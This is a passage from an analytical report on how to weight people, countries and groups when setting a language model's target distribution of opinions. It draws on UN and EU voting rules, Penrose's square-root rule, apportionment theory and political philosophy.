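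Training a model on a reward averaged over everyone does not preserve the minority's share either, except by coincidence. Suppose 70 per cent of people give yes a reward one unit higher than no, and the other 30 per cent prefer no by the same amount. The average reward for yes is then 0.4 higher. With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the trained model's odds of saying yes are

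(starting odds) × exp(0.4 / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. From even starting odds, the model says no 40 per cent of the time when β is 1, 12 per cent when it is 0.2 and 2 per cent when it is 0.1. It would match the minority's 30 per cent only at a β of about 0.47, and a question with a different split or different strengths of preference would need a different value. If the minority's preference were three times as strong, the average reward would favour no, in line with Harsanyi's sum of utilities and contrary to the headcount.

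The reply to the objection is therefore to change how the model produces answers, not how people are weighted. Equal weights per country would not reliably protect minorities. In the three-country example, they would lead a model that always gives the answer with the most weight to answer yes to everyone, although 64 per cent of people would say no. They also would not help a minority within a country, because the rest of that country would gain weight too.

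A group's proportional share may still be too small to matter. A people of five million would supply about 6 of every 10,000 answers in a worldwide target, and most users would never see one. The Supreme Court thought minorities should be protected by means other than control of the legislature. A model could, for example, present every reasonable answer, as in Overton pluralism, or adopt a minority's perspective when a user asks for it.

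### Opinions reported under pressure

In some countries, people may answer surveys with what they think is safe to say rather than what they believe. If a populous country's government punishes dissent, per-capita weighting could give the official position a large influence on the target, so a developer might want to reduce that country's weight.

Suppose a country with 17 per cent of the world's people reports 80 per cent support for a policy, while support elsewhere averages 40 per cent. The per-capita target is 46.8 per cent. Leaving the country out lowers the target to 40 per cent, but this replaces the unsupported assumption that the reported figure is accurate with another, that the country's inhabitants agree on average with the rest of the world. If their true support is 60 per cent, the correct target is 43.4 per cent, and both methods miss it by 3.4 points.

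Equal weights per country are also poorly suited to the problem. They reduce the effect of false answers from large countries and increase the effect of those from small countries, regardless of what their governments do. They also reduce the influence of people in large countries who answered freely, and of those countries' answers to questions on which the state has no position.

If fear changed respondents' answers, the survey failed to measure their opinions, and researchers need a better measure. They can use list experiments, in which people report only how many statements on a list they agree with. Half of the respondents see a list with the sensitive statement added, and the difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share of people who agree with it. Where no such data exist, a developer can give the target as a range. If true support in the example could be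 anywhere from 50 to 80 per cent, the per-capita target lies between 41.7 and 46.8 per cent. The developer could also leave the question out.

Censorship may also shape what people sincerely believe by limiting what they can read. The survey is then accurate, but one can still doubt whether such opinions should guide a model at all. That might be a reason to give these populations less weight, but someone would have to judge which populations had formed their views freely enough, and one-sided news and poor schooling affect opinion in many countries without formal censorship. People whose government already restricts what they may say would also lose influence over the model.

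## Why give every nation, culture or group the same weight?

Weighting by population would give India about 3,700 times the weight of Iceland. This is fair if individuals are the ones whose opinions count, but if nations count in their own right, it lets large nations outvote small ones on nearly everything. Defenders of equal group weights can argue that peoples have political standing, that small cultures could otherwise disappear from a model's answers, and that people in one country tend to make the same mistakes.

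### One state, one vote

The best-known example of equal weighting is the United Nations. *Chapter I* of the United Nations Charter bases the organisation on "the principle of the sovereign equality of all its Members". Under *Chapter IV*, each member has one vote in the General Assembly, and important questions need the support of two thirds of the members present and voting.

If all 193 members vote, two thirds means 129 of them. According to the national figures in Worldometer's *Population by country*, the 129 least populous members have about 727 million inhabitants in 2026. That is 8.8 per cent of the world's population, which StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026) gives as 8.30 billion. The same addition works for other thresholds:

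| Member states | Share of votes (%) | Share of the world's people (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 most populous | 5.2 | 56.6 |
| 129 least populous, enough for two thirds | 66.8 | 8.8 |
| 97 least populous, enough for a simple majority | 50.3 | 3.4 |
| 65 least populous, enough to block a two-thirds decision | 33.7 | 0.9 |

These shares have been fairly stable. WFM Canada's *Binding UNGA decisions without Charter amendment* (2017) put the 65 smallest states at about 1 per cent of the world's population. Its author opposed the two-thirds clause but accepted that it gives small states a significant voice.

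Applied to a target distribution, the same rule would give a person in Tuvalu, which has 9,362 inhabitants, about 158,000 times the influence of a person in India. Anyone who wants to follow the UN model has to justify that ratio, and the Assembly's history provides limited support. *General Assembly reforms to strengthen its effectiveness*, a chapter in a book on international institutions, attributes the rule to the uneven distribution of power at the time and to the wish of the "Big Four" (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and China) for an organisation that would not challenge their national prerogatives. Large states could accept equal votes in the Assembly because losing a vote there did them little harm. Assembly resolutions are mostly recommendations, and five permanent members have a veto on the Security Council, which can bind states. Large states would have no such protection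 under a target distribution, which determines the model's answers directly.

### Seats on the UN's AI panel

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, whose 40 members assess research on the technology's opportunities, risks and impacts each year. The members serve in a personal capacity. The resolution calls for "balanced geographic representation" and allows at most two members of the same nationality or affiliation.

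The resolution limits how many seats large states can hold, but it doesn't make all states equal, because there are only 40 seats for 193 states. According to the biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members*, China, Germany and the United States have two members each, and 34 other countries have one each. India has one member but would have seven if seats were proportional to population. Saint Kitts and Nevis, with about 47,000 inhabitants, also has one.

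Grouping the members by the UN's five regional groups, with the United States and Türkiye in the western one, gives a different picture:

| Regional group | Panel members | Seats in proportion to number of states | Seats in proportion to population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 8 | 11.2 | 7.6 |
| Asia-Pacific | 10 | 11.2 | 23.0 |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 6.8 | 3.2 |
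| Western Europe and others | 15 | 6.0 | 4.6 |

The western group has two and a half times as many seats as it would if every state were represented equally, and more than three times as many as it would if seats were allocated by population. The panel may also be less varied than its members' nationalities suggest. Of the 25 members from outside the western group, eight hold posts at universities in Western Europe or North America, including the members from Senegal, Iran, and Saint Kitts and Nevis.

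According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on its AI panel, the members were chosen mainly for expertise, from more than 2,600 applicants in over 140 countries, and the panel does not represent any country or group of countries. Its makeup is therefore not a UN ruling on whose opinions should count. Governments still cared about the balance. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records a vote of 117 to 2 in favour of the list. Uruguay, on behalf of the Group of 77 and China, called for the fair inclusion of developing countries in AI governance, while the United States voted against the list, citing sovereignty. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, a former negotiator for developing countries, describes a fragile balance in such bodies between political legitimacy and scientific credibility.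 A spread of nationalities might help with either, but legitimacy depends on whether governments and publics accept the panel, and credibility on whether its assessments are accurate.

### Do peoples have claims of their own?

The philosopher Will Kymlicka gave a liberal defence of group rights in *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995). He argued that people need options to choose among, and that they get them largely from a "societal culture", the shared language and institutions of a nation's common life. Members of a small nation may lose their societal culture because others outvote or outbid them on matters such as the language of schools and courts, a risk that members of a large nation don't have to worry about. Equal concern for individuals can therefore require special rights for the smaller group, including self-government and guaranteed representation.

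A widely used language model could put pressure on a small culture in a similar way. If Icelanders ask it about family life or religion and it answers in proportion to the world's opinions, only about one answer in 20,600 will reflect Icelandic views. Over time, its answers could weaken norms that Icelanders would rather keep or change on their own.

Equal weights are a poor remedy for this. If each of the 193 UN members had the same weight, Icelandic opinions would still account for only 0.5 per cent of the answers that Icelanders receive, and the Indian share of the answers that Indians receive would fall from 17.8 to 0.5 per cent. Self-government means that a people decides its own affairs, but equal weights would give every people a small, equal say in everyone else's. Kymlicka's argument better fits steerable pluralism, in which a model follows Icelandic opinion in Iceland and Indian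 opinion in India.

A developer sometimes has to choose one answer for everyone, for instance when it sets a default for users whose country it does not know. A defender of equal weights can then cite John Rawls, who in *The Law of Peoples* (1999) imagined representatives of peoples agreeing on principles for international relations without knowing the size of the population they represent. This resembles the version of Harsanyi's lottery that draws a country first and then a person within it. A representative who might speak for either Tuvalu or India has reason to protect small peoples.

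Cosmopolitan philosophers reject treating nations as the parties. Charles Beitz argued in *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979) that states, unlike persons, have no ends or will of their own, and that respect for a state's autonomy must rest on the interests of the people who live in it. Thomas Pogge stated the underlying premise in *Cosmopolitanism and Sovereignty* (1992), writing that human beings are the ultimate units of moral concern, each with equal status, and that nations matter only indirectly. On this view, a representative who does not know whether he speaks for ten thousand people or a billion should care which it is, because a bad outcome for the larger population harms far more people.

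Much of Kymlicka's position survives this criticism, because he also starts from individuals. Someone from a small culture may need protection that someone from a large one already has. But the protection should then depend on how vulnerable people are, and equal weights match vulnerability only loosely. Luxembourg and Suriname have similar populations and would get the same weight, whatever the pressure on their languages and institutions. Kymlicka also considered giving a minority enough seats in a legislature to express its views effectively, which might be more or less than its proportional share. That supports guaranteeing each group a voice, but not giving every group the same weight.

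Treating nations as equals is easier to justify when they have agreed to it, as UN members did by joining. If governments or peoples ever reached such an agreement about a shared model, a developer could cite it. Without one, someone who favours equal weights for peoples has to show that peoples have claims beyond those of their members, and Beitz and Pogge give good reasons to doubt that they do.

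### Governments, publics and peoples without states

Governments cast the votes in the General Assembly. *How democratic is the General Assembly of the United Nations?*, published by the UNPA Campaign, which wants a parliamentary assembly at the UN, points out that the delegates are diplomats chosen by the executive, so minority parties outside the government have no voice. It also cites Freedom House assessments that cast doubt on elections in about 77 member states, which then had about 48 per cent of the world's people.

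A developer can avoid this problem by using surveys, which record the split of opinion within each country instead of giving it a single bloc vote. Countries can still be weighted equally. But using surveys weakens the appeal to the UN Charter, because sovereign equality is a legal relation between states, which sign treaties and answer for breaking them. A national average of survey responses has no such standing, so anyone who wants it to count equally needs to argue that peoples, and not only states, should have equal weight.

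Article 1 of the Charter lists respect for the "equal rights and self-determination of peoples" among the UN's purposes, but only member states can vote, and many peoples have no vote of their own. The Kurds, for example, number in the tens of millions and live mainly in Türkiye, Iran, Iraq and Syria. Taiwan, Palestine and Western Sahara also have no vote in the Assembly, though Worldometer lists their populations as 23.0 million, 5.7 million and 0.6 million. If a developer used the UN membership list to define the groups, Tuvalu would get 0.5 per cent of the target and Taiwan, with nearly 2,500 times as many people, would get nothing.

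Giving every state equal weight reduces the influence of a people inside a large state, even if the survey reaches all of its members. Suppose 70 million people with their own language and customs live in a country of 1,400 million. Under per-capita weights, they supply 0.84 per cent of a worldwide target. With equal weights for 193 states, they supply a twentieth of their country's share, or 0.026 per cent. If peoples have equal standing, this is worse than a headcount, because it cuts their influence to about a thirtieth while raising that of the smallest states. A defender of equal group weights could give each people its own weight instead, but someone would then have to decide which groups are peoples.

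### Small cultures in a model's answers

The diversity argument holds that everyone loses something if a widely used model reflects only the largest cultures, and it applies whether or not peoples have rights. In *The Politics of Recognition* (1992), Charles Taylor proposed a presumption that any culture that has sustained a whole society for a long time has something important to say to all human beings.

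Weighting by population makes the views of small cultures rare in a model's answers. If a model answers a question 1,000 times in proportion to the world's population, the chance that at least one answer reflects Icelandic opinion is about 5 per cent, compared with over 99 per cent if 193 states are weighted equally.

The two schemes differ less on another measure of diversity, the chance that two users get answers from different countries. This chance is one minus the sum of the squared weights. It is 93 per cent for per-capita weights, which have an effective number of about 14 countries, and 99.5 per cent for equal weights. Equal weighting mainly helps the countries that would otherwise almost never appear.

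These countries may not add new opinions. If Icelanders answer a question much as Norwegians and Danes do, giving Iceland more weight only adds weight to a view already present. A distinctive minority within a large country might add more variety, but equal weight per state reduces its share. A developer who cares about diversity should therefore look at how much opinions differ, because a list of states is only a rough guide to that.

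Taylor's presumption doesn't support equal weights either. He treated it as a starting point for studying another culture, and rejected the demand that people declare all cultures equally valuable in advance, because he considered praise on demand condescending. People can listen carefully to a culture without taking the same share of answers from it as from every other culture.

A minimum share would keep small cultures present while taking much less weight from everyone else than equal weights would. If each of the 193 states were guaranteed 0.1 per cent of the target, these shares would total 19.3 per cent, and the rest could be divided by population. Icelandic opinion would then appear in about one in 1,000 answers, and India would still supply 14.5 per cent. Under Overton pluralism, where each answer presents the range of reasonable opinions, a rare opinion could appear every time.

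No choice of weights can preserve diversity in a model that always gives the leading answer, or supply knowledge that the model lacks. If the model has learned little about a culture from its training text, having it answer for that culture more often may only repeat a stereotype.

### When more people add little evidence

Suppose a developer wants to use people's answers to estimate a fact, such as the share of the world's children vaccinated against measles. People in the same country have often had similar schooling and watched similar news, so they tend to err in the same direction. Asking more of them averages out their individual errors but not the error they share.

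Let r be the correlation between the errors of any two people in a country, and let each person's error have a variance of 1. The average of n answers then has an error variance of r + (1 − r)/n. With n independent people, the variance would be 1/n. The number of independent people who would provide equally good evidence is therefore

effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Survey statisticians use the same formula when they interview several people in one household or village. With a correlation of 0.1, ten people count as 5.3 independent ones, 1,000 people count as 9.9, and a billion count as almost exactly 10. However large the population, this number can never exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation.

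If errors are independent between countries and equally correlated within them, the most accurate combination weights each country by its effective sample size. In the three-country example from the first section, each country has an effective sample size of 10, so the best weights are almost exactly equal. With equal weights, the combined estimate is as accurate as one from 30 independent people. With per-capita weights, that number falls to 14.6 because the estimate depends mostly on one country's shared error.

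This doesn't change much even if the correlation is very small. At r = 0.0001, India's population would be worth about 10,000 independent people and Tuvalu's about 4,800. Tuvalu would then deserve nearly half of India's weight, despite its tiny population.

Equal weights are best only if several conditions hold. One is that the correlation between people within a country, r, is the same in every country. Where most people repeat one official source, r might be 0.2, and the whole population would count as only 5 independent people. In a country with varied schools and newspapers, r might be 0.05, and the population would count as 20. The second country should then have four times the weight of the first.

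People's errors may also be correlated across borders. Consider a region of 20 countries that share a language and its media, where two people's errors correlate at 0.1 if they live in the same country and at 0.05 if they live in different ones. The whole region then provides as much evidence as about 19 independent people, while a single unrelated country provides as much as 10. When the region is combined with that country, the best weights give the region 66 per cent, whereas equal weights per country would give it 95 per cent. The epistemic argument supports equal weights for independent sources of evidence, but states are often not independent.

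This reasoning suits the UN's scientific panel, whose task is to assess evidence. If the panel had seven Indian members whose errors correlated at 0.1, they would be as informative as 4.4 independent experts. Seven members of different nationalities with independent errors would be as informative as seven. But nationality may matter less among scientists than among the public, and experts who trained at the same few universities could share errors even if they come from different countries.

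The argument does not apply to what people want. If 900 million people in a country oppose a law because they grew up with the same traditions, all 900 million still oppose it, and the law would affect each of them. Their agreement is not an error to correct, so leaving most of them out of the target because they agree would misstate what people want. Correlation within countries still matters when researchers design a survey, because interviewing people in more places gives a better estimate than interviewing more people in one place. But this affects how to choose the sample, not how much each population should count.

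Moral questions are harder to classify. Someone who believes that moral truths exist might treat opinions about euthanasia as evidence of the truth, and count a nation of a billion people as little more than a single source. The separate sources would then be traditions of thought, such as Catholicism or Confucianism, many of which cross borders. A developer who took this view would also have little reason to use distributional pluralism. If the aim is to find the true answer, the model should give its best estimate and its uncertainty, rather than sample answers in proportion to how many people or nations hold them.

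### Groups inside one country

Developers also weight age groups, ethnic groups, religions and income bands within a country. Sovereign equality is no reason to weight these groups equally, just as it isn't for Alabama's counties.

Kymlicka's argument applies to a few of these groups. Indigenous peoples and national minorities such as the Québécois had their own institutions before a larger state absorbed them, and he argued that this gives them stronger claims to self-government than immigrant groups have. His argument doesn't apply to people aged 30 to 44, because they have no societal culture that the rest of the country could outvote, and nearly everyone enters and leaves that group.

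Giving groups equal weight can also change the result a great deal when one group is small. Suppose a minority makes up 2 per cent of a country, and 90 per cent of its members support a proposal that 20 per cent of the majority support. Overall support is 21 per cent if each person has equal weight and 55 per cent if each group does. Equal group weights give each member of the minority 49 times the influence of each member of the majority.

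A minority may deserve extra weight on questions that affect its members more. For a question about sign-language interpretation, a developer might decide that deaf people have five times as much at stake as hearing people. If deaf people made up 2 per cent of the population, weighting by stakes would give them 9 per cent of the total weight. They would need 49 times as much at stake to reach half. Nobody would claim such a difference for most questions about tax or foreign policy, so a fixed equal weight for each group would give deaf people too much weight on those questions, even if the developer had good reasons to raise their weight on others.

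The epistemic argument is also weaker within a country, because all the groups share much of the same schooling and news. Suppose people's errors correlate at 0.11 within an age group and at 0.10 between age groups. Five large age groups with equal weights provide as much evidence as 9.8 independent people, and one age group alone provides as much as 9.1. Any other division of the weights among the five groups gives a value between these two, so a developer who wants better evidence about a fact would gain far more from asking people in another country.

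## What does apportionment theory recommend between the two?

Federal unions and international organisations rarely weight their members purely by population or purely equally. The European Union uses one compromise in its Council and another in its Parliament, and reformers have proposed a third for the United Nations. Economists and mathematicians have tried to work out which compromise is fair, but nearly all their arguments concern delegates who vote. Some of these arguments don't apply to a language model that samples answers from a target distribution, because it doesn't vote.

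### How the European Union weights its members

The Council of the European Union, where each national government has one representative, passes about 80 per cent of EU legislation by qualified majority. According to the Council's official explanation, *Qualified majority*, a proposal needs the support of at least 55 per cent of member states (15 of 27), which together must have at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Opponents can use the population condition to block a proposal only if they number at least four states.

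*Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (Council of the European Union, 2025) gives the population figures for votes in 2026. Germany has 18.47 per cent of the EU's people and Malta 0.13 per cent. Germany, France and Italy together have 46.8 per cent, but they cannot block a proposal unless a fourth state, which could be Malta, joins them. The 13 least populous states have 9.6 per cent of the population, but they can block any proposal by leaving it with only 14 supporters.

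A double majority doesn't assign each country a single weight, so it doesn't define a target distribution. A developer could still use it as a test, letting a model give one default answer only if that answer leads under both per-capita and equal weights. In the three-country example from the first section, "no" leads under per-capita weights and "yes" under equal weights, so neither would pass. When a proposal fails in the Council, the existing law stays in force, but a model has no such fallback and must still respond, perhaps by presenting both positions.

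The European Parliament uses degressive proportionality. The EU treaty gives each state between 6 and 96 seats (European Parliament, 2023). The European Council's *Decision (EU) 2023/2061* (2023) set the total at 720 for the 2024–2029 term, with 96 seats for Germany and 6 for Malta. On the 2026 population figures, Germany has about 870,000 inhabitants per seat and Malta about 96,000, so a person in Malta has about nine times the influence of a person in Germany.

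The number of inhabitants per seat should therefore rise with population, but the current seat allocation does not follow this pattern exactly. Spain has about 805,000 inhabitants per seat and Italy about 785,000, although Italy has 10 million more people. *Optimal Apportionment* (Koriyama, Laslier and colleagues, 2012) notes that rounding to whole seats makes perfect compliance impossible. But governments also negotiated the numbers without a fixed formula.

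The draft of the 2023 decision included a request for the Parliament to propose a permanent method by the end of 2026. The Parliament has published two studies with candidate methods. *Power Compromise* (2024) sets out a formula meant to represent both individual citizens and each state's citizens as a body, and to keep working if populations or the number of states change. The method in *A permanent system for seat allocation in the EP* (2024) would combine degressive seats for states with a "proportional completion" that restores equality between voters across the Union.

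The table applies five schemes to the 2026 figures. The fourth averages the Council's two criteria into a single weight, which the Council does not do.

| Scheme | Germany's weight (%) | Malta's weight (%) | Influence of a person in Malta, relative to one in Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per capita | 18.5 | 0.13 | 1 |
| European Parliament seats | 13.3 | 0.83 | 9 |
| Square root | 10.0 | 0.83 | 12 |
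| Average of population share and equal share | 11.1 | 1.9 | 25 |
| Equal per state | 3.7 | 3.7 | 145 |

All three compromises give Malta much more than its share of the population, but the most generous gives its people nearly three times as much influence as the least generous. An equal component helps the smallest states most, because half of an equal share is 15 times Malta's share of the population.

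### Schwartzberg's formula for the United Nations

The geographer Joseph Schwartzberg proposed replacing one state, one vote in the General Assembly with a weighted vote. In *Transforming the United Nations System* (2013), he set each state's weight at the average of three shares:

weight = (share of population + share of budget contributions + share of membership) / 3

The membership share is the same for all 193 states, 0.52 per cent. The UN charges the United States 22 per cent of its regular budget, the maximum, and Tuvalu 0.001 per cent, the minimum. With Worldometer's population figures for 2026, the weights are

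United States: (4.20 + 22 + 0.52) / 3 = 8.9 per cent

Tuvalu: (0.0001 + 0.001 + 0.52) / 3 = 0.17 per cent

A person in Tuvalu would have about 720 times the influence of a person in the United States, compared with about 37,000 times if every country had equal weight. Nearly all of Tuvalu's weight comes from its membership, while more than four fifths of the United States' weight comes from its contribution to the budget.

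The budget term also changes the balance among large states. India pays only about 1 per cent of the budget, so its weight would be about 6.5 per cent, less than that of the United States, although India has more than four times as many people. Each American would have nearly six times the influence of each Indian. This might be reasonable for an organisation that depends on its members' payments and needs rich states to accept its decisions. A developer who copied the formula would be weighting opinions partly by national wealth, and would need a separate argument for doing so.

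Schwartzberg's formula and the EU's rules are attempts to find weights that members might agree to. The theorists discussed next instead derived weights from a definition of fairness or welfare.

### Penrose's square-root rule

Lionel Penrose, a British scientist, published *The Elementary Statistics of Majority Voting* in 1946, when the United Nations was new. He considered an assembly in which each country has one delegate, who votes with the majority at home, and he wanted every citizen to have the same chance of deciding the outcome.

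A citizen decides the outcome only if her vote settles the majority in her own country and her country's vote settles the result in the assembly.

Her vote settles the national majority if everyone else in the country splits evenly. Penrose assumed that people vote independently and are equally likely to say yes or no, as if each tossed a coin. In a country of three voters, the other two split evenly half the time. In a country of five, the other four do so three times in eight. For a large number of voters n, the chance is approximately

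√(2 / (πn))

as Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2018), in *On the Egalitarian Weights of Nations*, explain. It is about 1 in 1,250 with a million voters and 1 in 2,500 with four million. Quadrupling the population halves a voter's chance of being decisive at home, whereas intuition might suggest that it falls to a quarter.

For citizens of both countries to have equal influence, the country of four million must therefore be twice as likely as the country of one million to settle the result in the assembly. If there are many countries and none dominates, a country's chance of settling the result is roughly proportional to its weight. The larger country should then have twice the weight, which is the square-root rule. Per-capita weights would give it four times the weight, and its citizens twice the influence of those in the smaller country.

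Penrose's square-root weights fail by his own standard if one country dominates. In the three-country example, they give the largest country 63.7 per cent of the weight. If each country voted as a bloc, the largest would decide every vote alone.

The EU Council's earlier voting weights came close to the rule, although governments had not adopted it. Kurz and colleagues found that the weights rose roughly with population to the power 0.47, so the rule's formula described them quite well. Poland's president and prime minister invoked Penrose when governments negotiated the Treaty of Lisbon, which replaced those weights. Kurz and colleagues remark that politicians have turned to his proposal when it suited their interests.

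### When people in a country think alike

The square root comes from the assumption that each voter decides independently, as if by tossing a fair coin. In a country of a million such voters, the yes share would nearly always lie between 49.9 and 50.1 per cent, but real countries are often far from evenly divided.

The result changes if a country's level of support is uncertain. Suppose that support for a new proposal is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent, and that each person independently votes yes with that probability. In a country of n voters, the chance that the other voters split evenly is exactly 1/n, or one in a million for a country of a million voters. A country with four times the people therefore needs four times the chance of deciding the overall vote if each person is to have equal influence. With many countries, that means weighting each one in proportion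 to its population.

Kurz and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for decisions with a range of options, such as the level of a tax. In their model, each delegate takes the position of their country's median voter, and the assembly adopts the weighted median of the delegates' positions. They proved that as the number of countries grows, a delegate's chance of being decisive becomes proportional to the country's voting weight multiplied by how densely its possible positions cluster at the centre of the range.

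If all individual positions are independent, then on most issues a large country's median is close to the centre, where the assembly tends to decide. This concentration near the centre grows with the square root of the country's population, n. A citizen's chance of being the national median is 1/n, so citizens of different countries have equal influence only if a delegate's chance of being decisive in the assembly is proportional to n. Being central already gives large countries a factor of √n, and weights proportional to √n supply the remaining factor of √n.

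If national influences also shift the opinions of everyone in a country together, national medians vary by a similar amount whatever the country's population. Large countries then lose the advantage of having more central medians, and weights proportional to population become fair.

Per-capita weights can be very nearly fair even when the shared influence within each country is very small, because the national medians still vary almost equally. Suppose that positions follow a normal distribution and that national influences account for one ten-thousandth of the variation between individuals. In a country of a million people, individual differences would add only about 1.6 per cent as much variance to the national median as the shared influence does, and even less in a larger country.

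*Fair Representation and a Linear Shapley Rule* (Kurz, Maaser and Napel, 2018) makes the result more exact by requiring each delegate's *Shapley value* to be proportional to population. If delegates add their weights one at a time, a delegate's Shapley value is the share of all possible orders in which that delegate's weight completes the majority. In the three-country example, weighting by population gives the largest country 80.5 per cent of the total weight, so it completes the majority in every order and has all the power. With many countries, Shapley values come close to the weights, so the rule approaches weighting by population.

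They also offer an argument against assuming independence. If people were interchangeable across borders, nobody could object to redrawing the borders to make constituencies equal in size, and the problem of weights would disappear. But countries would object, presumably because their people have something in common, and that is enough to undermine the square-root rule.

Other assumptions lead to different formulas for the weights. Kirsch and Toth (2021), in *Collective Bias Models in Two-Tier Voting Systems and the Democracy Deficit*, looked for the weights that bring an assembly's vote as close as possible to the margin in a referendum of the whole population. The best weights are proportional to population if influences on opinion stop at national borders. If some influences cross borders, each country's best weight is a constant, the same for all countries, plus an amount proportional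 to its population. A small country's vote then carries some information about opinion elsewhere, and this information is about as useful as the same information from a large country.

The United States Electoral College has this form, as does the guaranteed minimum share discussed in the previous section. Each state gets two electors for its senators plus a number that depends on its population. But the result depends on how people influence one another. *Optimal Weights in a Two-Tier Voting System with Mean-Field Voters* (Kirsch and Toth, 2021) analyzes a second model. If voters in this model influence one another only weakly, the best weights are a constant plus a part proportional to the square root of population. If strong influences pull all countries the same way, the countries nearly always agree, so any weights do equally well.

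### What each group has at stake

Equal influence is only one possible aim. Barberà and Jackson (2006), in *On the Weights of Nations*, asked which weights would maximise the total expected utility of everyone in a union. As Koriyama and colleagues summarise the result, a country's weight should be proportional to how much the issue matters to the country as a whole.

Internal disagreement reduces that stake. Suppose each of a million people would gain or lose one unit from a proposal. If they are unanimous, the country has a million units at stake. If they divide 60 to 40, the gains and losses mostly cancel, leaving 200,000. If each person is equally likely to gain or lose, independently of the others, the net stake is typically only about 800 and grows with the square root of the population. The same principle gives per-capita weights for countries whose people agree and square-root weights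 for countries of independent individuals.

In the three-country example, the net numbers are 560 million against the proposal in the largest country, 66 million in favour in the middle one and 6 million in favour in the smallest. Delegates with these weights would reject the proposal by 560 to 72. The difference of 488 million equals the margin in a headcount of all 1,740 million people.

A group's stake also varies by issue. A coastal country has more to lose from a bad fishing policy than a landlocked one. Koriyama and colleagues point out that people drafting a constitution cannot adjust the weights for this because they cannot know which issues will arise. An AI developer can set different weights for different topics, but would have to measure each group's stake, and every group would have a reason to exaggerate.

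### Diminishing returns to getting one's way

Barberà and Jackson add up gains and losses without considering who already wins often. Koriyama and colleagues assume that the more often people get their way in collective decisions, the less they benefit from one further success. Economists usually make the same assumption about money.

They illustrate it with two countries, where the smaller has n₁ people and the larger n₂. Each is internally unanimous, and the two disagree on a fraction α of decisions. Under majority rule, the larger country always gets its way and the smaller one only when they agree. Now suppose that a lottery settles disputes, and the smaller country wins with probability q. Its people get their way with frequency 1 − α + αq, and those of the larger country with frequency 1 − αq. If ψ(p) is the benefit of getting one's way with frequency p, total benefit is

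n₁ ψ(1 − α + αq) + n₂ ψ(1 − αq)

If benefit rises in a straight line, the total is highest at q = 0, and the larger country should win every dispute. With diminishing returns, the smaller country should win some of them if

n₁ / n₂ > ψ′(1) / ψ′(1 − α)

where ψ′(p) is the benefit of a small further increase in p. The condition is easier to meet when the countries are close in size, or when the smaller one rarely gets its way.

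Koriyama and colleagues use a standard family of benefit functions in which the value of a small further increase is 1/p^r. The parameter r, often called *inequality aversion*, measures how quickly returns diminish. If the smaller country has 20 per cent of the people, their formula gives it these shares of the disputes:

| Decisions on which the countries disagree | r = 1 | r = 2 | Only the worst-off person counts |
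|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 33% | 50% |
| 90% | 13% | 30% | 50% |
| 75% | 0% | 22% | 50% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

The case for letting the smaller country win some disputes depends on how often the two countries disagree. If they agree on half of all decisions, the smaller country's people already get their way half the time, and even r = 2 doesn't let them win any of the disputes. If only the worst-off person counts, the smaller country wins half of the disputes, no matter how many there are.

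For many countries that vote on yes-or-no questions, Koriyama and colleagues proved that the best weights are proportional to n × ψ′(p). The weights are degressive because citizens of larger countries win more often and so gain less from each further success. If benefit rises linearly with how often a citizen wins, the formula gives per-capita weights. If only the worst-off person's benefit counts, it gives each country equal weight. The proof does not need the coin-toss assumption, but it assumes that opinions in different countries are independent. Strong correlation between countries can overturn the result, because several small countries that always agree act as one larger country.

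When they applied the formula to the 27 EU members of the time, the weights were only mildly degressive. With r = 1, people in Germany would get their way 71 per cent of the time and people in Malta 50 per cent. Dividing these frequencies shows that a person in Malta should have about 1.4 times the influence of a person in Germany. With r = 2, the figure is 1.9. The seats the Lisbon Treaty gave the two countries implied a ratio of about 13.

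The ratios are small because alliances in the model change randomly from issue to issue, so a country with almost no power still wins half the time. Diminishing returns can justify giving Malta somewhat more than its proportional share, but the two calculations give it only 0.76 and 0.92 seats out of 751, not six. Defending the six-seat minimum requires another reason, such as the claim that every member state should have its main political parties represented, or that small states would not have joined without that minimum.

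### Which arguments carry over to a language model

A target distribution has no assembly or deciding vote, so a person's influence on it is their group's weight divided by its population, w(g)/N(g). Only per-capita weights make this equal for everyone. Penrose proposed square-root weights to make influence equal, but using them for the EU's members in a target distribution would give a person in Malta 12 times the influence of a person in Germany.

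His argument does apply if a developer first reduces each group to one answer. Suppose a developer builds a separate model for each country that always gives the country's leading answer, and sends each user's question to one of these models at random, with probability w(g). A person's opinion then matters only if the rest of the country is evenly split, and in that case it changes a share w(g) of all outputs. If people's opinions were independent coin tosses, expected influence would be proportional to

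w(g) / √N(g)

and square-root weights would make it equal for everyone, even with only three countries. In the three-country example, this system would say yes 36 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent if the same weights were applied to each country's full distribution of answers.

Even then, the coin-toss assumption has to hold. If national support could lie anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent, a person's chance of settling the country's answer would again be 1/N(g), and per-capita weights would equalise influence. The developer can also avoid the problem by using a mixture, which can keep the within-country divisions that surveys record.

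The same reasoning applies to Kirsch and Toth's results, which call for special weights because a delegate casts the same yes vote whether 51 or 99 per cent of the country agrees. A per-capita mixture of full national distributions reproduces the result of a referendum exactly, so no constant or square root is needed to correct the weights.

Some models give only the leading answer in the overall target, which training often encourages. This is closer to a vote, but each country's weight is still split among the answers in proportion to how many of its people chose each one. One person's effect on the weighted total is therefore w(g)/N(g), the country's weight divided by its population, so equal influence again requires per-capita weights.

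### Inequality aversion in a mixture target

The argument from diminishing returns also applies to language models, because it concerns how often people get their way, and a mixture can set that frequency directly. Koriyama and colleagues did not apply it to mixtures with many groups. The calculation below is original to this report and extends the first row of the two-country table, where the countries disagree on everything.

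Suppose every group is unanimous and no two groups favour the same answer. A model that samples from the target then gives group g's answer in a share w(g) of its outputs. Suppose also that a person's benefit depends only on the share of outputs that agree with them, and that an extra unit of that share is worth 1/w(g)^r. The aim is to choose weights that sum to one and maximise total benefit across all people.

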